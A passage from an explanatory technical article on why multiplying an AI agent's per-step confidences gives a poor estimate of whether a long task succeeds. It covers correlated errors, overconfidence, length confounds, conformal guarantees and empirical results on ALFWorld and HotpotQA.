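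The product is too low because of *Jensen's inequality*, which states that the average of a convex function over several values is at least the function of their average. The chance of completing T steps is x^T, where x is the chance of getting one step right. This function is convex in x, meaning that its graph curves upward. The average of 0.99²⁰ and 0.91²⁰ is 0.48, but the average of 0.99 and 0.91 is 0.95, and 0.95²⁰ is only 0.36. For two steps, the difference is exactly the variance of x across tasks, which is 0.04² = 0.0016. Longer runs contain many more pairs of steps, so a small variance can have a large effect.

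We can also see this in the conditional probabilities. Most hard tasks drop out of the group of clean runs early, so the group is increasingly made up of easy tasks. The probability that the next step is right, given a clean run so far, rises from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.977 at step 20 and 0.989 at step 50. The agent's per-step success rate on any given task never changes, although a plot of these values might suggest that the agent improves during the run.

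The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, or 35% overall. Squaring 0.35 gives a 12% chance of completing the same task twice in a row, but the correct figure is 19%. They recommend computing such values for each task and then averaging them. The gap is much larger for real agents. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a 2024 result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt. It succeeded on all eight of eight attempts 25% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

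The product is not a safe, cautious estimate, because it can be too low on average and still too high for hard tasks, which most need checking. For example, an agent that cannot distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, and reports 0.95 at every step, gets a product of 0.36 on every 20-step task, when the true probability of success is 0.82 for an easy task and 0.15 for a hard one.

### Errors that lead to more errors

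Steps are also correlated when an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.95 if all earlier steps were right, and 0.50 otherwise. The marginal probability that a step is right falls from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.78 at step 10, because more runs already contain an error by then. The product of the ten marginals is 0.22, but the true chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, because the 0.50 applies only after an error.

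If the average number of failures stays the same, positively correlated errors tend to produce more runs with many failures and more runs with none, so a long task tends to be more likely to succeed than the product suggests. Khanal and colleagues argue that it is less likely to succeed, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and they derive an upper bound on the chance of success that falls as the correlation rises. They correctly calculate that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but they overlook the increase in runs with no failures. For two steps that each have a 0.9 chance of success, with correlation 0.5, the product is 0.81 and their upper bound is 0.78, but the true chance that both succeed is 0.855.

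Their data may still be right. Across ten open-source models, success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. They report that, for most models, this fall is steeper than independent errors would cause. Positive correlation cannot explain that if the error rate per step is fixed, but a higher error rate on the longer tasks could, for instance because their steps are harder or because the model loses track of a long context.

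### Compounding overconfidence

Correlated errors alone rarely make the product too high, but overconfidence easily can. Suppose the steps are independent and each is right with probability 0.90, but the agent reports 0.95. Each factor is then 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 times its true value, and these ratios multiply. After 20 steps, the product is 0.358 and the true chance of success is 0.122, so the product is 2.9 times the true chance. After 50 steps, it is 15 times the true chance.

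Multiplying confidences over many steps requires far more accurate inputs than judging a single step, where an error of five percentage points may be acceptable. If the confidences are all too high by the same ratio, each must be within about 0.5% of the true value to keep a 20-step product within 10% of the truth. That accuracy is hard to verify. With 100 labelled steps and a true success rate of 0.90, the observed rate has a standard error of three percentage points, so even the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 could be due to chance.

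There is good evidence that agents are overconfident about their tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through a run, average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. By the end of the run, average confidence had fallen to 65%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of eventual success after every tool call in software-engineering tasks. All were overconfident on average. The Claude Sonnet models became more so as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. These models are no longer the latest. Both papers measured confidence in the whole task, so their figures can't be used as ratios for individual steps. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that an agent's step confidences are accurate to within a fraction of a percent.

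### When the two errors cancel

Lin and colleagues separate the effects of the reported confidences and of dependence by adding and subtracting the product of the marginals:

∏c_t − R = (∏c_t − ∏p_t) − (R − ∏p_t)

Here ∏ means the product over all steps. The left-hand side is the error in the estimate. The first bracket, the *confidence term*, is the amount by which the product of the reported confidences exceeds the product of the marginals. The second bracket, the *dependence term*, is the quantity in Proposition 2. It is positive when each step is positively coupled to the prefix before it, and because it is subtracted, it then offsets overconfidence.

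The table compares three agents on the earlier example of 20-step tasks of mixed difficulty, where the true chance of success is 0.48 and the product of the marginals is 0.36. Each agent reports one fixed confidence at every step.

| Reported confidence | Product | Confidence term | Dependence term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.00 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.9644 | 0.48 | +0.13 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
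| 0.98 | 0.67 | +0.31 | +0.13 | +0.18 |

The agent that reports 0.95 is calibrated at every step, but its product is too low. The product for the overconfident agent, which reports 0.9644, exactly matches the average success rate on 20-step tasks, but this is a coincidence that depends on task length. At 5 steps, its product would be 0.83 and the true success rate 0.79, and at 50 steps they would be 0.16 and 0.31. Recalibrating the agent's confidences would also remove the match at 20 steps, because the product would drop to 0.36. A product that matches the overall success rate is therefore weak evidence that the step confidences are accurate.

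The two terms can also cancel when the agent is not overconfident. The agent that could tell simple requests from awkward ones has an average product of 0.53, which equals the true success rate. The product of the marginals is 0.49, so both terms are +0.04. The confidence term is positive here because the agent's confidences vary with difficulty. An agent that reported 0.728 at every step would have the same average product and the same two terms, but its estimate would be wrong for both types of request.

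Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the average error that allows for correlation among the reported confidences. They stress that the product can be miscalibrated even when the average error is zero, since runs with a high product could succeed too rarely and runs with a low product too often.

They measured both terms on models answering chains of questions. Only one of the four conditions had a measurable positive correlation between step errors. In that condition, the average confidence term was about +0.47 and the dependence term was about +0.05, so the product overestimated the chance of success by roughly 0.42. Allowing for the correlation would have slightly raised an estimate that was already far too high, so the confidences needed correcting first.

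## Why does the product become uninformative over long runs?

Lin and colleagues found this large overestimate on chains of only four questions. Agents often take ten or twenty times as many steps. At that length, the product has five problems with different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Good and bad runs both end near zero

Suppose an agent reports 0.97 at every step when a run is going well and 0.93 when it is going badly.

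| Steps | Product, good run | Product, bad run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |

The two products are furthest apart at about 20 steps. After that both fall towards zero, and by 100 steps anyone who reads them as probabilities would conclude that both runs had almost certainly failed. Similarly, if a monitor raises an alarm when the product drops below one half, and the agent reports 0.95 at every step, the alarm goes off at step 14 of every run.

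Agents complete long tasks more often than a product near zero would imply. When Lin and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, it completed 51% of the tasks, and its runs averaged 33.5 steps. An agent that reported a confidence of 0.95 at every step would get a product of 0.18 for a run of that length.

One low value can also make the whole product very small. Twenty steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.36, but if one of them drops to 0.05, the product is 0.02. The low value may not reflect doubt. Hathidara reads the agent's confidence from a tag in its reply and substitutes 0.5 when the tag is missing or garbled. This does little harm there because each value already covers the whole task and the values aren't multiplied. In the example above, each substitution would nearly halve the product, and three would cut it to about a seventh.

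The runs keep their order even when their products crowd near zero. The logarithms of the two 100-step products, −3.0 and −7.3, are easy to tell apart, and with enough past runs one could fit a curve that converts such logarithms into success rates. But the order depends mostly on how long the runs are.

### Ranking by product is largely ranking by length

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so

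log(product) = T × (average log confidence)

The average log confidence is −0.030 for a run with 0.97 confidence at each step and −0.083 for a run with 0.92, a ratio of less than three, while run lengths can easily differ by a factor of ten. A 10-step run at 0.92 has a product of 0.43 and a 30-step run at 0.97 has a product of 0.40, so ranking by the product makes the 10-step run look safer even though it is less confident at each step.

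The product of step confidences shrinks as a run gets longer, so if longer runs fail more often, the product can seem to predict failure even when the confidences contain no information. On ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues report that runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16.3 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest type averaged 46.1 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Suppose there are equal numbers of runs of each type, all of average length, and an agent reports 0.95 confidence at every step. The product is 0.43 for every easy run and 0.09 for every hard one, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Among runs of the same type, all the products are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

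Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by length and comparing every score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far and the step limit. On ALFWorld, the product ranked Qwen's runs no better than this baseline did. The baseline must not use the run's final length, which a monitor cannot know during the run and which can reveal the outcome. In their HotpotQA experiment, 77% of the runs that took exactly three steps succeeded, but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit did. Many of the runs that reached the limit never gave an answer, so they counted as failures.

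Length and difficulty can also inflate the scores of much more elaborate predictors. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compared a baseline built on three length features with a classifier that uses 2,048 of the model's internal activations. With all tasks pooled, the length baseline had the higher AUROC after one, three, five and ten turns, by 0.03 to 0.09. Among attempts at the same task, it scored 0.502 to 0.503, which is about chance. Another predictor had an AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but exactly 0.500 within tasks, presumably because all attempts at a task look alike before the first action. The paper also found that checkpoints placed at a fraction of the run, such as halfway, leak its final length, because their position is known only after the run ends.

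A score that picks out hard tasks helps someone deciding which tasks to check by hand, although a step counter may do this equally well. But someone choosing among five attempts at one task needs a score that separates better attempts from worse ones. Comparing runs at the same step removes the effect of length, because all the products then have the same number of factors.

On some tasks, the product tends to rank successful runs as riskier than failed ones. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that sequence probability, the product of token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.205 for predicting failure on airline customer-service tasks, far worse than guessing. One possible explanation is that the successful runs were longer, since sequence probability falls as text gets longer. The paper instead attributes the result to dependencies between steps that local confidence doesn't capture.

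Results also depend on how answers are graded. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that baselines using only answer length did well when grading relied on an answer's wording or on numerical representations of the text, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, favours shorter answers, so any score that also favours them does better under it.

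### Small errors in the confidences grow with every step

Over 100 steps, a confidence of 0.99 per step gives a product of 0.37, while 0.98 gives 0.13. A difference of one percentage point per step therefore changes the estimate for the run by a factor of almost three. Small errors of the same sign roughly add up over the steps, so to keep the product within 10% of the true value, each confidence must be accurate to about 0.1% over 100 steps, compared with 0.5% over 20.

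Models' stated confidences are much coarser than that. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidences took at most 12 distinct values on any dataset. Suppose the correct confidence is 0.985 at every step, so the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.22. An agent that rounds to whole percentages will report 0.98 or 0.99, and the product will be 0.13 or 0.37. If it rounds to multiples of five, it will report 0.95 or 1.00, and the product will be 0.006 or 1.

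Random rounding errors would distort the product less because they partly cancel. If an agent rounded to the nearest five points and the errors were independent, each would be about 1.5%, and the error in a 100-step product would typically be about 15% rather than the 150% they would add up to without cancelling. But in *Rescaling confidence*, one value dominated each model's responses. If an agent repeats the same number step after step, the errors are likely to have the same sign and add up.

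The coarseness comes partly from reading only the text. A model that writes "95" has also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. If it gives the second digit a 0.7 probability of being 5 and a 0.3 probability of being 8, the expected value is 95.9, which can be used as the confidence instead. *Evaluation Pitfalls* calls this method *verbalization logprobs* and found that it produced at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, compared with at most 12 for the plain text. The method requires access to token probabilities, and the finer confidences aren't necessarily more accurate.

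Recalibration would need many labelled steps. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.98 from one of 0.99 takes about 600 steps if the difference must equal two standard errors, and more if steps in the same run tend to fail together. Coarse confidences are less of a problem for judging single answers. In *Rescaling confidence*, AUROC stayed fairly high despite the rounding, so the confidences still roughly separated right answers from wrong ones.

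### Guarantees for single steps do not add up

Some methods give each step a guarantee instead of a confidence. *Conformal prediction* returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. For the flight search, the set might hold both of the city's airports. The guarantee holds however good the model is, but it requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the past examples used to set the threshold and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Exchangeability can fail when the kind of request changes.

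These guarantees combine no better than success rates do. With a 95% guarantee per step, the lower bound of Boole and Fréchet again reaches zero at 20 steps, so nothing is guaranteed about the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves the general form, which follows from the *union bound*. If each of k steps has at most an α chance of a miss, the chance of no misses is at least 1 − min(1, kα).

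The standard fix, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error among the steps. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps requires a 99.75% guarantee at each step, which makes the sets larger and takes more data. A conformal threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 past examples, which is 19 for 95% and 399 for 99.75%. According to *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), the correction holds however the errors depend on one another but is too cautious when they are positively correlated, which is likely in pipelines whose steps share inputs and a language model's representations of them.

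Calibrating all the steps together avoids the union bound. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) does this for pipelines with a fixed number of stages. Suppose we have 19 past runs, know the right answer at every stage, and want a 90% guarantee for the whole pipeline.

1. For each past run, give every stage a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, and keep only the run's largest score.
2. Sort the 19 largest scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold.
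3. In a new run, include at each stage every candidate that scores no higher than the threshold.

Every set contains the right answer exactly when the new run's largest score is within the threshold. If the new run is exchangeable with the past ones, its largest score is equally likely to have any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds for any number of stages, however they depend on one another, because the method compares whole runs.

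Kotte tested this on a three-stage text pipeline that finds names in news articles, links each to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it a type. With a target of 90%, calibrating the stages separately covered all three in 86.5% of cases, the Bonferroni correction in 93.4%, and joint calibration in 96.4%. In a synthetic extension to six stages, separate calibration fell to about 53%, which is 0.9⁶, while joint calibration stayed near the target.

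The results do not fit the theory well. With 1,000 calibration examples, no tied scores and a 90% target, joint calibration should cover between 90.0% and 90.1% of cases, so the observed 96.4% is surprisingly high. Coverage was also 96.4% at a 95% target, which suggests that many examples had the same score. At an 80% target, coverage was only 76.6%. The test articles may have been harder than the calibration articles, since the first stage alone covered 86% of test examples but about 90% when Kotte mixed the two sets and split them again at random. At the 90% target, joint calibration covered every example in the easier four fifths but only 82% in the hardest fifth. The guarantee allows this because it is only an average over all cases.

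Kotte expects the method to carry over directly to agents, but agents differ from this pipeline. Their runs vary in length, and a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. Someone would have to know the right action at every step of the calibration runs. If a warning makes the agent stop or ask a question, its later runs no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Even if the set contains the right airport, the agent may not choose it.

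Proposition 2's bound on the error of the product of the marginals also loosens as runs get longer. Lin and colleagues work out a case with 20 steps, each right 90% of the time overall. They also assume 90% accuracy after a clean prefix when they compute how rare clean prefixes become. The bound exceeds 1 once the prefix coupling at every step reaches about 0.13, and it is uninformative from there on because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The last step alone contributes 0.76 times its coupling. Finding a tighter bound for long runs is still an open problem.

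### Few runs stay clean long enough to measure

The chain rule needs the conditional success probability q_t, and only runs with no earlier error provide data on it. At a hazard of 5% per step, about 377 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without an error, 81 reach step 50, and 6 reach step 100. Among the 81, we would expect about four failures at step 50. The estimated hazard has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a true hazard of 5% could easily appear as 2% or 8%. Matching the precision that 1,000 runs give at step 1 would take more than 12,000 runs.

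Pooling the steps helps if the hazard is the same throughout. The first 50 steps of the 1,000 runs include about 18,500 with a clean prefix, enough to reduce the standard error to less than 0.2 points. But the hazard may well change. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, it falls from 5% at step 1 to about 1% at step 50, so a single pooled rate would be too low early in the run and too high late in it. Confidences fitted to the pooled data would have the same fault. Lin and colleagues advise reporting calibration separately for each step, along with the number of runs behind each figure.

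If the environment can be reset, researchers can get more data on late steps by restarting the agent many times from the few clean states they have. If it can't, Lin and colleagues suggest that fitting an estimate for the whole run may be better when there are enough labels. Each of the 1,000 runs has a known outcome, even if it contained an error, so all of them stay in the sample.

### Dividing by length has the opposite fault

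A common response to these problems is to take the T-th root of the product, which gives the *geometric mean* of the step confidences. It doesn't shrink as runs get longer, but it also ignores their length. A 5-step run and a 50-step run with a confidence of 0.95 at every step both have a geometric mean of 0.95. If the confidences are correct and one error ruins the task, the 5-step run succeeds 77% of the time and the 50-step run 8%.

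Readers should also check which formula a paper means by "product". In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the strategy with that name is the geometric mean. The paper links this strategy to an estimate in which one low-confidence step collapses the score for the whole run, but over many steps one such step has little effect on the geometric mean. For the 20-step run with one step at 0.05, the product is 0.02 and the geometric mean is 0.82. The paper also found that the choice of aggregation rule can matter more than the choice of uncertainty method, so two papers' results for "the product" may disagree because they used different formulas.

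Normalising does not always remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that even length-normalised scores for single answers still depended on length. Its method fits a line that predicts the score from the length, then subtracts the prediction. If the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.30 for answers of a certain length and one of them scores 0.36, its corrected score is 0.06. This improved the scores on translation, summarisation and question answering. Applied to an agent, the method would compare a 40-step run only with other runs of about 40 steps, and so ignore any tendency for long runs to fail more often.

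The length of a run can help predict failure, so normalising by length can discard useful information. *TokUR* (2025) tested length normalisation on detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Normalisation consistently lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood and of the paper's own score, both of which had benefited from longer solutions being wrong more often. But it raised the AUROC of another score, Self-Certainty, from 0.24 to 0.71 on one of the three datasets. Whether to normalise therefore depends on the score. One way to avoid the choice is to record the average log confidence and the number of steps separately, and use past runs to estimate how much each one matters.

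### Where multiplying still works

Lin and colleagues think the product may be a useful approximation for short runs and for pipelines that reduce the dependence between steps. How short a run must be depends on how the product is used. The table shows how three of the problems grow. Its second column assumes a reported confidence of 0.99 and a true success rate of 0.98, and its last column assumes a hazard of 5%.

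| Steps | Product ÷ true chance | Chance that no step misses, guaranteed by 95% per step | Runs in 1,000 that reach this step clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 75% | 815 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 0% | 377 |
| 50 | 1.66 | 0% | 81 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 0% | 6 |

Over five steps, small errors in the confidences barely change the product. If every confidence in the flight change were one percentage point too high, the correct product would be 0.44 instead of 0.46, which would hardly alter the traveller's decision. But badly calibrated confidences still make the product unreliable in a short run, as happened with the chains of four questions.

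The product can stay informative over longer runs if something independent of the agent verifies each step. The gain is the same as when an agent repairs its own errors. If a check catches 90% of errors in time, a hazard of 5% becomes 0.5%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.08 to 0.78. Verification also makes q_t easier to measure. If each step starts from a state that has passed a check, evaluators can test step 50 on its own 1,000 times instead of relying on the 81 clean runs that reach it.

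The check's errors have to be independent of the agent's, so asking the same model to review its own work may not be enough. This is easier with code, because tests and type checkers can partly verify a step without relying on the model's opinion. Lin and colleagues also mention context isolation, which means giving a step only the information it needs instead of the whole history, so that an early mistake has fewer ways to affect later steps.

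## How strongly are step errors linked in real agents?

The size of the dependence term depends on how often errors occur in the same runs. Few researchers have measured this, because it requires labeling every step. Lin and colleagues measured it for chains of unrelated questions and for ALFWorld's household tasks. They also tested the product of stated confidences on HotpotQA, whose steps have no exact labels.

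### Chains of unrelated questions

Lin and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer chains of four unrelated questions, and counted a chain as successful only if all four answers were right. The questions were either school mathematics problems from GSM8K or trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model answered them either in one shared context or each in a fresh context. Each of the four combinations of dataset and context had 150 chains.

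| Condition | Accuracy per question | Correlation between errors (95% interval) | Accuracy to the fourth power | Chains that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared context | 0.782 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K, fresh contexts | 0.792 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA, shared context | 0.740 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA, fresh contexts | 0.730 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) | 0.28 | 0.29 |

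The fourth column is close to the product of the marginals. It is within about 0.01 of the true success rate in the three conditions with almost no correlation. In the remaining condition it is 0.05 too low, as expected when errors are positively correlated.

The product of the model's *stated* confidences was much too high in every condition. Qwen's confidence per question was 0.90–0.98, so the average product was 0.65–0.91, but only 29–42% of chains succeeded. Lin and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns several inputs into one probability, to five summaries of each chain's confidences: the mean, the lowest, the highest, the product and the number of steps. The regression does not account for dependence between steps, yet it cut the calibration error from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. Most of the product's error therefore came from the confidences themselves.

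The one positive correlation is weak evidence. Its interval only narrowly excludes zero, and Lin and colleagues did not correct for testing four conditions, which makes a false positive more likely. They suggest that reasoning may carry over between mathematics problems but not between trivia questions, though the experiment cannot test this. No question in a chain used the answer to an earlier one, so the near-zero values do not mean that agents make independent errors. Lin and colleagues therefore treat these correlations as a lower bound for agents that act on their own results.

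### Household tasks with up to 50 steps

In ALFWorld, an agent that leaves a mug in the wrong room has to go back for it, so one step's result affects the next. Lin and colleagues ran two models on the same 134 tasks, with up to 50 steps per task and three or four attempts at each on average. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of 512 runs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded in 32% of 416.

The game includes an expert planner that can find a plan to reach the goal from any state. Lin and colleagues call a step right if it does not make the remaining plan longer. About 96% of steps pass this lenient test, so they also tried two stricter ones. Because the models attempted tasks several times, Lin and colleagues could measure the prefix coupling among attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

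| A step is right if it … | Qwen3.5-9B (95% interval) | Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| does not lengthen the plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| is an action the game allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| makes strict progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The coupling is positive for both models, although Llama's interval includes zero under the lenient label. Qwen's value is more than ten times larger under the strictest label than under the most lenient, so a correlation between step errors means little without the definition of an error.

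Under the lenient label, the product of Qwen's marginals underestimated the chance that every step was right. Over 20 steps, the product was 0.49 and the true chance was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.14, about half the true chance of 0.27, even though the coupling across all runs was only 0.079. That coupling was more than twice the value among attempts at the same task, which suggests that differences in difficulty between tasks account for much of it.

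Even the true chance that every step was right would not have been a good trajectory confidence. Of Qwen's 512 runs, 201 contained a step that lengthened the plan, and about 20 of those still succeeded. Since 263 runs succeeded in total, about 68 of the 311 runs without such a step must have failed, presumably because the agent used up its 50 steps before reaching the goal, even though it never moved backwards.

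Runs with an error usually failed. After the first error, both models got the plan back to its earlier length about 60% of the time, but only 10% of these Qwen runs and 8% of these Llama runs went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to undoing the damage, which uses up the step limit. Harder tasks could also cause both more errors and more failures. The models' stated confidence gave little warning of the first error, averaging 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama at that step.

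### The product against the step number

At every step, Lin and colleagues asked the agents for their confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. They multiplied the action confidences up to each step and compared the product with the outcome of the run. As a baseline, they fitted a logistic regression that used only the step number.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps each, and got 66% right. Its runs were short, with 201 taking exactly three steps.

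| Task and model | Calibration error, product | Calibration error, step number | AUROC, product | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.084 | 0.046 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.193 | 0.021 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the product separated successes from failures somewhat better than the step number did, but its probabilities were somewhat worse calibrated, a difference that could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the baseline on these runs, enough that some would look significant by luck, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The product's advantage in ranking remained significant after the correction. The agent's own forecast for the whole task, with an AUROC of 0.591, had no advantage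 that did. Lin and colleagues advise reading all the HotpotQA comparisons as descriptive. The product started far above the success rate and ended below it, so its average error understates how misleading it was at any given point in a run.

Qwen2.5-32B dates from 2024, and Lin and colleagues warn against treating its results as evidence about current frontier agents. They therefore repeated the experiment on the same questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026. It answered 72% correctly in an average of 2.7 steps. With runs this short, the step number ranked runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). The product ranked them better, and the difference remained significant after correction, but its calibration error was more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's. With the newer model, a different signal was useful for ranking, but the probabilities were still poorly calibrated.

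On ALFWorld, where failing runs tend to be longer, the step number did at least as well as the product on every measure. For Llama, the product was significantly worse at both ranking and calibration. The product's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.109. A forecast of zero at every step would have scored 0.110, so multiplying Llama's confidences gave forecasts about as good as assuming that every run would fail.

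The product collapsed because the step confidences on ALFWorld were too low. Qwen's were about 0.23 below the true success rate over the first ten steps and 0.31 below it over the last ten, and Llama's were 0.11 and 0.13 below. If steps are right 96.5% of the time and an agent reports 0.74 for each, the product after 20 steps is about 0.002. For Qwen, the true chance that all 20 steps were right was 0.62. Underconfidence and positive coupling both made the product too low here, whereas overconfidence made it too high on the chains of questions. Part of the gap may come from the lenient label, which counts a step as right if it doesn't move backwards. An agent asked whether its action is correct may be judging whether the action helps, which is a stricter test.

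The evidence for long runs comes only from these two small open models, since the test with Gemini used short runs. Lin and colleagues also discarded 3 of Llama's 16 batches of runs because the expert planner took too long, which may have removed some difficult situations from the sample.

### From underconfidence to overconfidence

The agent's forecast for the whole task drifted as the run went on. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA:

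| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 |

The agent was underconfident at step 1 and overconfident from step 3 onwards. Most runs had finished by step 4, and most of those still running went on to fail. The agent lowered its forecast for them, but not by enough. The last rows contain few runs, but when Lin and colleagues resampled the data 5,000 times, the late gap exceeded the early one every time.

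Averaging over all steps hides this drift because the early and late errors have opposite signs. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts with a single curve for all steps, the overall calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 grew from 0.32 to 0.41. Someone relying on the overall figure would therefore trust the forecast too much at step 6, where it is least accurate.

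Late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecast went from 0.12 too low over the first ten steps to 0.42 too high over the last ten. Llama's was too high throughout, by 0.30 early and 0.83 late, and Gemini's was also too high at every step on HotpotQA. These forecasts are separate from the action confidences that are multiplied together. On ALFWorld the action confidences became more underconfident during the run while the forecasts became more overconfident, so checking one reveals little about the other. The forecasts' drift also doesn't measure how strongly errors are linked, because it would arise even with independent errors if an agent didn't adjust its forecasts enough for how long it had been running.

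### Errors that follow errors

Step errors look much more strongly linked in runs on real software and computer tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* compared neighbouring steps in about 2,400 runs, using labels for every step. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a right step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. On tasks in a computer terminal, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

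If errors are equally common at both steps, the correlation between them is the difference between these two rates, which is about 0.37 for software engineering and 0.53 for terminal tasks. We can estimate what this does to the product by supposing that each step depends only on the one before it. The overall error rate then settles at 4.8% in software engineering and 11.2% on terminal tasks. Runs in this collection average about 30 steps:

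| 30 steps | Product of marginals | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Terminal tasks | 0.03 | 0.20 |

However, the rates pool many models and tasks, so part of the link may come from differences in difficulty and not from one error causing the next. On ALFWorld, comparing attempts at the same task cut Qwen's coupling by more than half, and these rates aren't adjusted this way. The labels may also make errors look clustered, because a step counts as wrong if it takes the run away from any path that could solve the task. An agent that follows one bad plan for five steps may therefore appear to make five errors.

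Language-model judges tried to separate new errors from those caused by an earlier one. By their count, the share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This is closer to evidence of a cascade, but it depends on the judges' opinion of what caused each error. Two judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. The paper attributes this difference to feedback, since a failing test exposes an error the agent has not noticed. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct treats every error as fatal, so it would greatly underestimate success in the software runs, however strongly the step errors were correlated.

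Wang and colleagues traced a mistaken plan or belief through each of 95 failed runs. Agents kept reusing it in 74 of the runs, and no response fully removed it in any. But 34 of the runs also contained a second fault that did not result from the first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looked for *self-conditioning*, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. It estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled this pattern, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld.

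Both sets of figures come from failed runs, so they leave out errors that did no lasting harm. Such errors may be common, since *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search and write up answers. Deciding where an error begins is also partly subjective. Wang and colleagues' language-model annotator chose the same step as the existing human labels in only 45% of 88 runs. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the annotator looked for the earliest fault and the human labels marked the decisive one.

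### Does an agent have a half-life?

Evidence about dependence can also come from final outcomes, without step labels. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR measured how agents' success falls as tasks take a person longer to complete. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord showed that a model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits these results about as well as METR's own curve.

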